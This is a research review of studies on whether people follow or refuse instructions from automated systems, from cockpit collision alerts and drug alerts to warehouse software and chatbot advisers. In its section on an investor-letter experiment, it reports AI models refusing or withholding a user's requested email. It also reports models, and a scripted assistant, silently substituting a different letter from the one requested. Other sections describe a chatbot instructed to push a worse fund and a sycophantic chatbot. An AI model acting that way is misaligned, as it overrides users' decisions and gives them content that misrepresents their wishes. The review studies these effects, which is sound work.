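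The share of crews who did the opposite is less certain. Drozdowski and Michalski put it at 34 percent in an earlier article, but they warned in a later report that the strict method may overcount opposite responses. Even so, the figures leave little doubt that many pilots don't carry out the commands as they should.

The radar data can't show why pilots didn't follow commands. *TCAS RA Not Followed*, by EUROCONTROL and IATA, summarises a survey of 3,800 pilots from 95 countries, who had not followed 15 percent of commands. The main reason, given in 45 percent of those cases, was that they had seen the other aircraft. The 15 percent figure is much lower than the radar study's, perhaps because pilots who responded weakly thought they had complied.

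It is hard to judge another plane's path by eye, even though seeing the plane may feel like a good reason to ignore the machine. Fifty-six seconds before the collision, the Tupolev's commander announced that the Boeing was in sight. The navigator later predicted that it would pass beneath them.

Pilots may also regard some commands as unnecessary. TCAS can command a crew to level off when two aircraft are climbing or descending quickly towards assigned heights that are a safe 1,000 feet apart. About two-thirds of the commands in the radar data were to level off, although the researchers did not report how many of these were unnecessary.

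Real commands are so rare that crews have to get most of their experience in training. EUROCONTROL and IATA report that pilots are less likely to disregard commands if they regularly practise realistic, unannounced scenarios in a simulator. Yet pilots train for the less common commands only about 30 percent of the time, according to *TCAS RA Survey*. Manufacturers have also tried to make compliance easier. Airbus describes one function that helps crews fly the commands accurately and another that reduces the number of commands in congested airspace.

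### False alerts in air traffic control

Air traffic controllers have their own warning system, which alerts them when two aircraft seem likely to come too close. Unlike pilots with TCAS, they get many false alarms. If false alarms make people ignore warnings, as in the fable of the boy who cried wolf, controllers would be expected to respond less often or more slowly to real alerts where a larger share of alerts are false.

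Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, used radar records of 497 alerts at five US control facilities to test whether false alerts make controllers respond less to real ones. Forty-seven percent of the alerts were false. But controllers at facilities with more false alerts did not ignore more of the real ones or respond to them later, and aircraft there did not come too close to each other more often.

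This differs from the laboratory, where false alarms usually reduce compliance. In one such experiment, *Dual-Task Performance Consequences*, student pilots complied less with traffic alerts as the system became more prone to false ones. (They also did better at flying, perhaps because they spent less attention on the alerts.)

One explanation is that controllers don't need the alerts as much, because they watch the traffic on radar. Wickens and colleagues found that they often acted before the alert sounded. As in the experiment with the hostile ships, this can make compliance misleading. A controller who has already turned an aircraft away may seem to comply with alerts even if the alerts don't influence him.

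The comparison also covered only five facilities, so a moderate effect could easily have gone unnoticed, and the facilities may have differed in traffic, staffing and other ways. The result is still useful evidence that a high rate of false alerts need not make experienced staff miss real conflicts, as long as they have another way of noticing them.

This may not apply where nearly every alert is false. When 47 percent of alerts are false, more than half are real, so a controller has good reason to check each one. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62 percent of conflict alerts in US en-route centres were nuisance alerts, as were 91 percent of warnings about aircraft flying too low. In *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024), experts reviewed 315 conflict alerts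 from 11 months in West African airspace and judged all but two to be false. A controller there who ignored every alert would have been right more than 99 percent of the time, but might have missed the two conflicts judged to be real.

### Packers who change the box

Warehouse workers receive instructions constantly, and they can often see at once whether an instruction makes sense. In the warehouses of the Chinese retailer Alibaba, software prescribes which items to pack together, in what order and in which box. *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that packers departed from the software's instructions for 5.8 percent of packages, and that this slowed packing.

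Sun and colleagues distinguish two reasons workers depart from an instruction. Sometimes the worker has information the software lacks and finds a better solution. In other cases, the worker can't carry out the instruction exactly, or doesn't want to make the effort. For example, a box may be large enough in theory but hold the items only if the packer fits them together like a puzzle.

The researchers then used machine learning to predict which packages workers would move to a larger box, and adjusted the instructions for those packages in advance. In a randomised experiment, workers switched to a larger box for 23.8 percent of the targeted packages under the new system, compared with 29.5 percent under the old one. Average packing time for those packages fell by 4.5 percent.

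Compliance therefore improved without any message meant to repair trust. Some of the original refusals had been sensible responses to instructions that were hard to follow. A company that had treated every departure from the instructions as distrust might have spent money persuading packers to use boxes that slowed them down.

Managers can also have good reasons to override software. Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don’t like an algorithm dictating their jobs* reports that managers were bypassing a system that recommended staffing levels. Some complained that it reacted to brief slowdowns by recommending cuts that didn't suit conditions on the floor. Amazon planned to rely more on enforcement, according to the newsletter. That would increase compliance whether or not the managers were right, and would stop the company from learning from their corrections.

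### The same work from a person or a machine

Perceived intent can matter at work even when nobody refuses an instruction. In *The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity*, Bai, Dai and colleagues (2022) report a 15-day experiment at another Alibaba warehouse, where workers collect products from shelves using lists of about 20 items. Half of the workers scanned a barcode to get each list from a machine, and the other half got it from a person, but the same algorithm assigned the lists in both groups.

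When assignments seemed to come from an algorithm, workers thought the process was fairer by about one standard deviation, which is a large difference. They also collected items 15.6 to 17.9 percent more efficiently. UCLA Anderson Review's *Startling Productivity Leap* reports that the gain was largest among the workers most sensitive to unfairness.

Some warehouse picking lists involve heavier items or more walking than others. A worker who gets a bad list from a person may suspect favouritism, as Olin Blog (2021) explains, but one who gets it from a machine may put it down to bad luck. In most of the experiments on failures, by contrast, suspicion fell on the machine. The warehouse workers may have preferred the machine because they thought it had no favourites, even if they didn't think it cared about them.

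The experiment involved only 50 workers, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain, although a second experiment with different workers had similar results. Before the experiment, workers took printed lists from a pile on a table, so both the machine and the human distributor that Bai and colleagues compared were new. The experiment therefore can't show whether the machine made people work faster than usual or the human distributor made them work more slowly.

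The workers also had little choice about doing the tasks on their lists, and they earned an hourly wage. Their feelings about fairness could affect how fast they worked, but a compliance rate would probably not have shown the difference. In jobs like this, researchers need to measure effort as well as compliance.

*Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025) describes mixed results from earlier research on whether workers do better under an algorithm, with gains mainly where workers value impartiality and expect human managers to be biased.

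The quality of the assignments matters too. In *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026) studied 95 legal analysts at Peru's environmental enforcement agency, who handled 1,405 cases. Some analysts received their cases from managers and others from an algorithm. The algorithm reduced the share of cases finished on time by about 5 percentage points, from roughly 40 percent. Managers had been giving complex cases to experienced analysts, but the algorithm did not match cases to analysts in this way.

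Workers in Alibaba's warehouse got the same assignments from different apparent sources, whereas in Peru the assignments differed. The two results are compatible because people can think an algorithm is fair even when it gives them work that suits them badly. The Peruvian agency also tested suggested completion dates, a gentler kind of instruction. These raised on-time completion by about 4 points, with the benefit mostly in cases that managers had assigned.

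### Drug alerts and justified refusal

Prescribing software warns clinicians about problems such as allergies, drug interactions and doses that are unsafe for patients with poor kidney function. Clinicians override many of these alerts. In a 2006 review, van der Sijs and colleagues reported override rates of 49 to 96 percent. In 2014, Nanji and colleagues reported that clinicians at US outpatient practices had overridden 53 percent of about 157,000 alerts. These figures are old, and software changes may have altered the rates since.

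Nanji and colleagues also had reviewers judge whether a sample of the overrides was appropriate, and about half were. The results for two kinds of alert show why the override rate alone is a poor measure of distrust:

| Type of alert | Clinicians overrode | Share of overrides judged appropriate | Inappropriate overrides per 100 alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 77% | 92% | About 6 |
| Kidney function | 78% | 12% | About 69 |

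Clinicians overrode allergy alerts and kidney alerts about equally often, but they were mostly right to override the first kind and mostly wrong to override the second. A hospital that tried to lower its overall override rate might therefore push clinicians to withhold drugs that patients could safely take. Even an inappropriate override does not always show distrust, since the clinician may be in a hurry or may dismiss the alert out of habit without reading it.

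How readily a person should refuse an alert depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. If p is the chance that the alert is right, c is the cost of following a needless alert, and h is the harm from ignoring a correct one, the person should follow it when:

p > c / (c + h)

Some invented numbers illustrate why a strict rule can make sense in a cockpit while clinicians need to be able to reject an alert. If a collision is 10,000 times as bad as a needless climb, the crew should follow a command to climb if it has more than about a 0.01 percent chance of being right. If the harm an alert warns of is only 4 times as bad as a needless change of drug, the clinician should follow the alert only if it has more than a 20 percent chance of being right.

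The consequences also fall on different people. A pilot is on board the aircraft, so wrongly ignoring a command endangers the pilot too. A clinician who dismisses an alert saves time, but the patient bears most of the risk. She is still accountable for the prescription whether she follows the software or overrides it.

Clinicians may get little feedback on their decisions. If a doctor changes a drug after an alert, she never learns whether the original drug would have done harm. Courts face a similar problem, because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, developed a method to deal with this in bail decisions. They found that 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random.

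Clinicians may be better or worse than judges at overriding software. But the study shows that an evaluation of overrides should compare the result of the person's decision with the likely result of following the instruction.

### When an AI catches a person's mistake

In many workplaces, the person who receives advice never deals with the machine directly. For example, a patient may get advice from a doctor whose software has just flagged a dangerous prescription. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) used a simulated session with a university adviser to test how such a correction affects trust.

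The 157 participants played students choosing courses with an adviser. Depending on the condition, the adviser worked alone, asked an AI to check the schedule, or had an AI monitor the work automatically. In half of the conditions, the adviser at first overlooked an invalid course. The adviser or the AI then caught the error, so every student ended up with a valid schedule.

The error still lowered trust in the adviser. With no AI, average trust was 85 out of 100 when the adviser made no error and 64 when they did. When the adviser asked the AI to check, the averages were 83 and 67. Catching the mistake did not significantly raise trust in the AI. Ratings of the adviser's integrity and benevolence also fell, although nothing suggested that the mistake was deliberate.

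It is reasonable to trust an adviser less after seeing them make a mistake, even if someone else corrects it. The participants may have been less reasonable about the AI, which had shown that it could catch an error. But they saw it do so only once and did not learn how it found the error.

Kim and colleagues found no significant difference between the kinds of AI support in how much an error reduced people's willingness to use the adviser again, but they may have missed one. On a seven-point scale, willingness was 2.0 points lower after an error with no AI, 1.2 lower when the adviser asked the AI to check, and 0.6 lower when the AI monitored automatically. A rough 95 percent confidence interval for the gap between the largest and smallest reductions is 0.2 to 2.5 points. Because this comparison was chosen after the fact for its large gap, it is a reason to run a larger experiment, not evidence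 that monitoring protects advisers.

If the main result holds in medicine, a visible safety check could make patients safer but reduce their trust in their doctor. Doctors might then prefer checks that patients can't see. The experiment can't show whether the result holds in medicine, because planning a course schedule involves much lower stakes and the AI was always right.

### How a failing machine affects its human partner

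A machine's failure can also make people less helpful towards it. In *Exploring the effect of automation failure on the human's trustworthiness* (Centeio Jorge, Bouman and colleagues, 2023), 54 people played two rounds of a game in which they and a virtual robot moved boxes out of a house. Each sometimes had to call the other for help with boxes too heavy to carry alone. In the second round, half of the participants had a robot that broke boxes and put them in the wrong places.

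In the group whose robot failed, trust in the robot fell from 4.1 to 1.4 on a five-point scale, and the average time people took to answer its calls for help rose from 15 to 30 seconds. These people also rated themselves as less reliable partners than before. In the other group, trust hardly changed, and the average response time fell from 12 to 7 seconds as people got used to the game.

Other signs of cooperation did not change significantly. There was no clear drop in how often people asked the robot for help or how many boxes they carried with it, and hardly anyone broke boxes on purpose. Response times varied widely between people, so the size of the delay is uncertain.

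The participants may not have resented the robot. If it was likely to drop the next box, they could score more by carrying light boxes alone than by spending time helping it. Either way, the robot would wait longer for help. In a real warehouse, such delays could make a faulty robot's performance look worse than its errors alone would explain.

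## Do people respond to chatbots' directions in the same way?

People change their decisions on a chatbot's advice about as much as on a person's, and sometimes more, even when they say they would rather hear from the person. It is less clear how they respond after a chatbot fails, partly because they often don't find out about the failure. A guide robot is obviously wrong when it stops in a dead end, but a chatbot gives fluent reasons for a bad suggestion and can answer objections to it. It may also have a friendly manner, and the company behind it may profit from the advice.

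### Preferring a human, following the machine

Antipov (2026) reports in *Ненавидите нейросети?* that the psychologists Constanza Musso and Andreas Kappes ran three investment experiments with more than 1,250 people and real money at stake. Most participants said beforehand that they would prefer a human's financial advice to an AI's. They made a provisional decision, received a recommendation from a randomly assigned human or AI, and could then change how much they invested. The AI's recommendations influenced them about as much as the human's. In one experiment, people who trusted AI less were more likely to choose a human adviser, but the AI's advice influenced them no less.

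Musso and Kappes suggest that people can dislike AI for reasons that have little to do with a particular piece of advice. Someone who resents AI for threatening jobs may still think its warning about a risky investment is sensible.

This helps make sense of algorithm aversion. Dietvorst and colleagues measured which forecaster people chose. When Musso and Kappes asked people to choose an adviser, most also preferred the human, but the preference made little difference once they had received the advice. A person who would never open a chatbot to ask about savings could therefore still follow the advice of one that appears in their banking app.

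The findings came out in November 2026, but much of the data is probably older. A poster by Musso and Kappes (2023) describes two experiments, one with 138 people over 32 rounds and the other with 578 over 26. *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making* gives the same total of 716 people. Antipov does not name the AI model, and people may respond differently to a current chatbot than they did to an adviser labelled "AI" in 2023. The researchers also did not test whether the advice was good, so we can't tell from the experiments whether people were right to follow it.

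HEC Paris describes field and online experiments with one of Germany's largest savings banks, in which customers followed AI-based investment advice more closely when a banker acted as gatekeeper. A banker who passes on a recommendation also appears to endorse it, so the customer has two advisers who agree.

### A well-liked adviser that agreed with people

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, November 2026) reports an experiment with 572 people. Some acted as advisers. The others entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Before deciding, they chatted with ChatGPT-5.5 or one of the human advisers, or received no advice.

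| | ChatGPT-5.5 | Human adviser | No advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average donation | £25.80 | £28.30 | £30.40 |
| Adviser's words per conversation | 525 | 65 | |
| Adviser affirmed the person's plan | 87% | 47% | |
| Adviser suggested an amount | 64% | 33% | |
| Average amount suggested | £36.70 | £35.90 | |

People rated the chatbot as more trustworthy than the human advisers by 0.92 standard deviations, and as more convincing by about the same amount. They also found it more sycophantic, meaning it agreed with and reassured them more. But the differences in donations could all be due to chance.

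The chatbot may still have had some effect. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference between the chatbot group and the group without advice, calculated from the published figures, runs from about £10 less to £1 more for the chatbot group. The chatbot is therefore unlikely to have made people much more generous, but it could have made them noticeably less generous.

The lack of a clear effect is also weak evidence that people can resist a chatbot, because this one seldom asked them to do anything they didn't already want to. As with the weight of advice, influence is hard to measure when the advice matches what the person already had in mind. When the researchers asked ChatGPT-5.5 directly how to divide the money, it allocated the full £97 to charity all 20 times. In conversation, it suggested giving less than £37 on average. Maier and colleagues think it adapted to what each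 person wanted.

People who found their adviser more sycophantic also tended to find it less manipulative, with a correlation of about −0.4 for both chatbots and humans. But agreement is a poor sign of good intentions, since a company might build a chatbot that agrees with its customers in order to keep them.

### A chatbot with a fund to sell

A chatbot can substantially change people's decisions when it has a fixed aim. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) asked people to set up a savings plan and choose between two index fund providers. Evidence Investor's *When AI financial advice misleads by design* (2026) reports 3,700 participants. Participants earned more if they invested well, according to the University of Bayreuth (2026).

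Both funds tracked the same imaginary index, but one provider charged a lower commission on each purchase and the other charged a lower management fee at the end. If a person puts in the same amount every period, the final value is:

final value = (amount − commission) × (1 − management fee) × growth of the index

The growth term is the same for both providers, so one fund is better however the market moves. Suppose provider A charges a commission of 1 and a management fee of 5 percent, while provider B charges a commission of 4 and a management fee of 1 percent. For someone investing 100 each period, the product of the first two terms is 99 × 0.95 = 94.05 for A and 96 × 0.99 = 95.04 for B, so B is always better. For someone investing 50, the products are 46.55 and 45.54, so A is always better, though few people would see this at a glance.

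Some participants could ask a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini, which the researchers had instructed to promote one of the funds, chosen at random. Without advice, about 64 percent of people chose the better fund. That share rose by 23.6 percentage points, to about 87 percent, when the chatbot promoted the better fund, and fell by 29.3 points, to about 34 percent, when it promoted the worse one.

People resisted bad advice slightly more than good advice. Assuming the chatbot moved people only towards the fund it promoted, it won over about 65 percent of those who would otherwise have chosen wrongly and about 46 percent of those who would otherwise have chosen correctly. This difference offers little protection, because a chatbot that promoted each fund half the time would leave people choosing correctly about 61 percent of the time, slightly less often than with no adviser.

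The chatbot had about the same influence on another group, who had reason to suspect its provider's motives. For this group, it appeared to come from the investor's bank, and the researchers disclosed that the bank had a financial interest in the choice. Greubel and colleagues cite an experiment by Salvi and colleagues in which disclosing sponsorship also did not significantly reduce how well a chatbot sold sponsored products. Smith and colleagues' warning labels did reduce a chatbot's influence, perhaps because they were about particular replies.

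Ignoring the bank's interest was fairly reasonable in this experiment, because the random draw made the bank as likely to gain from the better fund as from the worse one. Anyone who did the opposite of what the chatbot recommended would have been wrong half the time. Outside the experiment, a bank may well earn more from the fund with higher fees, which would be a good reason to doubt its chatbot's recommendation. The experiment doesn't show whether people would respond to the bank's interest in that case.

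### Does the chatbot's manner make people comply?

Greubel and colleagues also paid human advisers a commission to promote one of the funds, and these advisers influenced people's choices less than the chatbot did. When both promoted the better fund, the share of people who chose correctly was 9.9 percentage points higher with the bank's chatbot than with the human advisers. When both promoted the worse fund, the share who chose wrongly was 13.6 points higher with the chatbot. The difference was smaller for advisers who worked in finance, but the chatbot still had more influence.

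No simple feature of the chatbot's style clearly explains its advantage. It exchanged about as many messages as the humans, used similar arguments, such as the fees, and gave a clear recommendation about as often. Its replies were longer and more analytical, but such differences explained little of the gap. A persuasiveness score for each conversation explained much more, but the score came from GPT-5 mini, the same model the chatbot ran on. If the model rates its own way of writing more highly, the score may reflect that bias as well as real persuasiveness.

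The donation experiment showed that a friendly manner does not guarantee influence. Human likeness did not reliably increase influence either in *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026), where GPT-4o wrote explanations for several AI advisers' predictions. When the explanations had a more human tone, people found the advisers more useful in some tasks but on average performed no differently.

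### Wrong answers that nobody notices

The earlier trust equations assume that people learn of each failure. But the investors in the fund experiment chose a provider only once, and making the choice didn't show them whether it was a mistake. To find out, even someone who later saw their final balance would have had to work out what the other fund would have paid.

The Beta model shows what happens when people miss errors. If they count every unnoticed error as a success, and give successes and failures equal weight, their trust approaches:

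1 − (share of answers that are wrong × share of errors they notice)

If a chatbot is right 80 percent of the time and a person notices one in four of its errors, their trust will settle at 1 − 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.95. If they give each error they notice four times the weight of a success, their trust will settle at 0.83, still slightly above the chatbot's true reliability. So even people who weigh errors heavily can overtrust a chatbot if they seldom notice its errors.

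Using a chatbot can also make people more confident in their answers. Evidence Investor reports that Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave measured this effect in experiments at the Wharton School. It is part of a wider pattern called "cognitive surrender", in which people accept an AI's answer with little scrutiny. People who feel sure of an answer have less reason to check it, so they are more likely to miss an error.

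Disagreement may have the opposite effect. *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions* (Salvador, 2026) describes an experiment with 440 people, published in August 2026, in which a computer's recommendation contradicted their judgement. Advice with an AI label was linked to lower confidence, especially among people who rejected it. The two findings are compatible if people gain confidence when an AI supplies or supports their answer and lose it when an AI contradicts them. Advice may therefore affect even people who reject it, and someone who refuses one recommendation but is left less sure of their own judgement might accept the next.

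### The letter that changed the decision

Sometimes a chatbot directs people without appearing to give advice. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) reports an experiment from July 2026 in which 360 US adults managed an imaginary $10,000 investment in a startup. They wrote a letter with an AI assistant urging others to invest. Later in the story, the main investor withdrew $6,000. All the participants then chose to withdraw completely, signed a statement giving a reason, and told the assistant to write a letter cancelling their investment.

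No live model took part. Yang had written all the assistant's replies in advance, and each participant saw one of six responses to the request:

| Assistant's response | Sent any letter | Sent the cancellation they had asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote the cancellation letter | 88% | 88% |
| Wrote a letter suspending the investment instead | 87% | 12% |
| Asked whether the person wanted its view first | 61% | 61% |
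| Openly resisted, citing their earlier work together | 60% | 60% |
| Questioned the decision in general terms | 55% | 55% |
| Questioned it by citing the person's own main reason for investing | 47% | 47% |

In the group that received the suspension letter, 45 of 60 people (75 percent) sent it. The full text was in the chat, but nothing marked it as different from what they had requested. They hardly felt that the assistant was questioning their decision, rating it 2.6 out of 7 on that question, compared with 2.5 among people whose assistant had done as they asked.

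The 75 percent figure may overstate how many people failed to notice the change. Afterwards, 34 of the 45 said they wanted to suspend the investment, and only 11 still wanted to cancel it. Some of the 34 may have read the letter and preferred it, while others may have adjusted their stated wishes to fit what they had sent. Even when the assistant wrote the correct letter, 43 percent changed their minds and ended up preferring a suspension. The 11 who still wanted to cancel, 18 percent of the group, are therefore the clearest cases of a letter contradicting its sender's wishes.

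The result is still worrying because a quick check could easily miss the error. A person who asks for a letter to investors and receives a well-written one may look only at the tone. In the experiment, people who asked for a change of tone got another suspension letter. They got the cancellation letter only if they pointed out that the content was wrong.

When the assistant openly resisted, every letter people sent was the one they had requested, but many people sent nothing. How the assistant objected seemed to matter less than whether it objected. When it cited the person's own reason for investing, people sent 8 percentage points fewer letters than after a general challenge, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 25 points fewer to 9 points more. Even when it politely asked for permission to comment, people sent far fewer letters than when it simply obeyed. Inconvenience may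 explain some of the drop, since people in these groups had to repeat their instruction before they got a draft.

Real models can behave like the scripted assistant. Yang had six of them help a simulated founder think through taking a company public. The founder then decided to keep it private and asked for an email telling the board. In 90 attempts, the models wrote the requested email 9 times, withheld it 45 times, and wrote one announcing a pause or delay instead 36 times. GPT-5.4 announced a pause or delay in 13 of 15 attempts and Gemini 3.1-Pro in 11, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 withheld the email every time. All the attempts used one scenario with a sudden change of mind, so the figures do not measure how often this happens in ordinary use.

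### Several AIs advising at once

Tsuchiya and Baba tested whether consulting more than one AI helps people catch mistakes. Their 260 participants in Japan made 50 predictions each, about whether someone earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a person on a speed date would want to meet their partner again. After giving a first answer, participants saw advice from one, three or five AIs and could change it. The AIs were simple prediction programs called decision trees, each right 70 percent of the time, and GPT-4o put their reasons into words.

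In two of the tasks, three advisers were better than one. In the income task, average accuracy was about 74 percent with three advisers and 71 percent with one. Five advisers brought no further gain.

The risk lies in unanimous advice. The table shows what people with three advisers did when their own first answer differed from the majority's:

| Task | Switched to the majority's answer: all three agreed / two against one | Kept their own correct answer against a wrong majority: all three agreed / two against one |
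|---|---|---|
| Income | 84% / 44% | 21% / 60% |
| Reoffending | 56% / 28% | 42% / 75% |
| Dating | 63% / 35% | 32% / 65% |

Tsuchiya and Baba describe the response to unanimous advice as overreliance. Some of it was sensible, though, because agreement between advisers is evidence. If each is right 70 percent of the time, their errors are independent, and both answers are equally likely at the start, the chance that the majority is right depends only on its lead, k:

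P(majority is right) = 0.7ᵏ / (0.7ᵏ + 0.3ᵏ)

A two-to-one majority has a lead of one adviser and is right 70 percent of the time, the same as a single adviser. When all three agree, the lead is three and they are right 93 percent of the time. A person who is right 64 percent of the time, the average in this experiment, should usually defer to unanimous advice.

The calculation fails if the advisers make the same mistakes. In the extreme case, three copies of one model always agree, and their unanimous answer is right only 70 percent of the time. The experiment's programs had learned from samples of the same data, so they probably shared some errors. Commercial chatbots may share errors too if they have learned from similar text. A user who gets the same answer from three of them can't easily tell whether they reached it independently.

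Disagreement among advisers can also make their advice less helpful. People became more accurate after seeing advice that was split two to one or four to one, but not after seeing advice that was split three to two. If the advisers' errors were independent, the two-to-one and three-to-two splits would be equally good evidence, since the majority leads by one in each. Tsuchiya and Baba attribute the difference to confusion.

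Few participants felt that the advisers had pushed them. On a scale from 0 to 6, average ratings of pressure were between 1.1 and 1.6 in every group. Social pressure can work without people noticing it, but many participants may simply have treated the majority's view as the best guess available.

### When students notice a tutor's mistake

Vu, Shi and Hsu (2026), in *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?*, studied people who did notice errors. During the 2025–26 academic year, 27 computer science students explained pieces of Python code in two text-based tutoring sessions. They believed one tutor was human and the other was an AI. In fact, the same researcher played both tutors without using an AI model.

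Some students reported that their tutor had marked a correct answer wrong, misunderstood a question, or set a problem that was too easy. There were five such reports for each tutor. Students thought less of a tutor who made a mistake, but they usually excused it or played it down, especially if the tutor admitted and corrected it. Vu and colleagues found no consistent difference in how students reacted to the "human" and the "AI".

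Two students excused their tutors for different reasons. One tutor praised an answer that was backwards, and the student realised it was wrong only when the tutor showed model answers. The student called the tutor's mistake "expected" and said that "AI doesn't remember a lot". The other tutor, supposedly human, marked a correct answer wrong but soon corrected the error. That student commented, "We humans make mistakes."

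Both students were forgiving, but their explanations imply different things about the next instruction. If an AI has a poor memory, it will probably make the same kind of mistake again, so the student should check its later marking. An ordinary human slip is weaker evidence of future mistakes. These two remarks don't show that students in general explain mistakes this way.

The students' doubts about the AI had more to do with whether it cared. Eleven questioned whether an AI could offer real connection or concern. On a scale of closeness to the tutor with a maximum of 24, the median was 19 for the "human" and 16 for the "AI", but the difference was not significant after the researchers corrected for testing four scales. But thirteen students described the two tutors' feedback as similar. Students could therefore doubt that the AI cared and still find its directions useful, much as Musso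 and Kappes's participants used advice from a source they would not have chosen.

Vu and colleagues also cite a 2009 study by Lipnevich and Smith in which some students discounted praise they thought came from a computer, because they assumed the computer praised everybody. Their reasoning is sound, and it applies equally to a chatbot that approves of nearly every plan.

The tutoring study recorded what students thought of their tutors after a mistake, but not whether they became less likely to follow the next hint. Biswas and colleagues' experiment comes closer to measuring this, because people could stop handing trials to the AI after seeing it make an error. But their AI was a simulation that supplied answers and, unlike a chatbot, could not apologise, defend a wrong answer or talk someone into trying again.

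## How can people learn to follow the right instructions and refuse the wrong ones?

People who follow a machine's correct instructions equally often can differ widely in how often they follow its wrong ones. Suppose an app gives Ann and Ben the same 100 left-or-right instructions, 80 of them correct. Both follow 72 of the correct ones, but Ann follows 18 of the wrong ones and Ben only 6. When they refuse an instruction, they turn the other way, so Ann turns the correct way 72 + 2 = 74 times and Ben 72 + 14 = 86 times. Each would have made 80 correct turns by obeying every instruction, so using their own judgement gave Ann six fewer correct turns and Ben six more.

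### Sensitivity and readiness to comply

Signal detection theory, which describes how people pick out signals from noise, separates Ben's skill from his general willingness to comply. It assumes that each instruction strikes a person as more or less sound, and that the person follows any that seem sound enough. Right instructions seem sounder on average, but the two kinds overlap. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations:

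d′ = z(share of right instructions followed) − z(share of wrong instructions followed)

The function z turns a share into a position on a bell curve, so 50 percent becomes 0, 90 percent becomes 1.28 and 30 percent becomes −0.52. Ann follows 90 percent of both kinds, so her d′ is 1.28 − 1.28 = 0. Ben's is 1.28 − (−0.52), or about 1.8.

A change in Ben's overall trust moves his cut-off for "sound enough" but does not change his d′. If a failure makes him wary and he follows only 56 of the right instructions, he will also follow 2 of the wrong ones and refuse the other 18. He will then be right 74 times, no more often than Ann. If he becomes more trusting and follows 76 of the right ones, he will also follow about 9 of the wrong ones and be right about 87 times. Ann can gain from more trust too, but even if she followed every instruction, she would be right only 80 times. Average trust is therefore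 a poor target for designers, because raising it makes people follow more wrong instructions as well as more right ones.

People can also reach the same accuracy while treating a system's advice differently. In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, people judged whether pairs of photographs showed the same face, with help from a system that was right 95 percent of the time. Thirty-seven people also scored exactly 95 percent. Eight of them accepted every one of the system's decisions, while another eight corrected both of its errors but overturned two of its correct decisions.

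### Did the advice change the answer?

To leave out people who were going the machine's way already, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, have people answer once before they see the advice and again afterwards, and count only the cases in which the first answer and the advice differ. They define two measures:

- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switches to the advice, out of those where the person was wrong at first and the advice was right.
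- Relative self-reliance is the share in which the person keeps their own answer, out of those where the person was right at first and the advice was wrong.

Both names use "reliance" for following advice, which Meyer calls compliance. A perfect score on both measures is 1. Someone who never follows the machine's advice scores 0 on the first and 1 on the second, so neither measure means much alone.

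Their own experiment illustrates this. They analysed 199 people who judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from an AI that was right about half of them. Without explanations, people switched to right advice 30 percent of the time (relative AI reliance) and kept their own right answer against wrong advice 72 percent of the time (relative self-reliance). Schemmer and colleagues take the 72 percent as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But people switched to wrong advice the other 28 percent of the time, almost as often as to right advice, so they mostly kept their first answer whatever the AI advised. They did a little better when the AI highlighted the words behind its verdict, switching to right advice 39 percent of the time and to wrong advice 31 percent.

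Researchers have not yet agreed on how to measure whether people follow right advice and refuse wrong advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and found that ten used Schemmer's approach and another ten used simpler counts of how often people followed wrong advice and refused right advice. Twenty of the 22 studies tested mainly novices, so the results may not apply to pilots or doctors.

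If a machine's errors are purely random, people can't learn which instructions to refuse. They can then only apply the choice rule to the machine's overall accuracy, as Schemmer and colleagues point out. If the errors follow a pattern, such as a map showing farm tracks as roads, people can learn the pattern or the machine can warn them about it.

### Confidence and statements of weakness

The simplest warning a machine can give is to show how confident it is. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) compared this with two other kinds of information. They asked 272 US adults to predict whether each of 40 people earned more than $80,000. An AI that was right in 32 of the 40 cases assisted everyone except a control group, which scored 78 percent without it.

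One group saw only the AI's answers. A second was also told that the AI was right 80 percent of the time. A third saw the AI's confidence in each answer, and a fourth saw how accurate it had been for similar individuals, to show its strengths and weaknesses. In the eight cases where the AI was wrong, the figures shown to the third and fourth groups were misleadingly high four times and suitably low four times. The table gives each group's average score and its odds of following the AI, relative to the group that saw only the answers.

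| Information shown | Score | Odds, AI right | Odds, AI wrong and figure too high | Odds, AI wrong and figure low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 79.0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Overall accuracy | 79.6% | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Confidence | 82.5% | 2.1 | 2.8 | 0.6 |
| Accuracy for similar people | 81.5% | 2.2 | 1.9 | 0.6 |

Telling people the AI's overall accuracy raised the odds of following its advice by about a third, whether the advice was right or wrong, as would be expected if it shifted their cut-off for accepting advice. The rise for wrong advice could be chance, however. The other two displays helped people tell good advice from bad, and both groups scored slightly above the AI's own 80 percent. But people also followed wrong advice more readily when the figure shown was too high. This roughly cancelled out the benefit, so neither display clearly reduced compliance with wrong advice across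 all eight errors.

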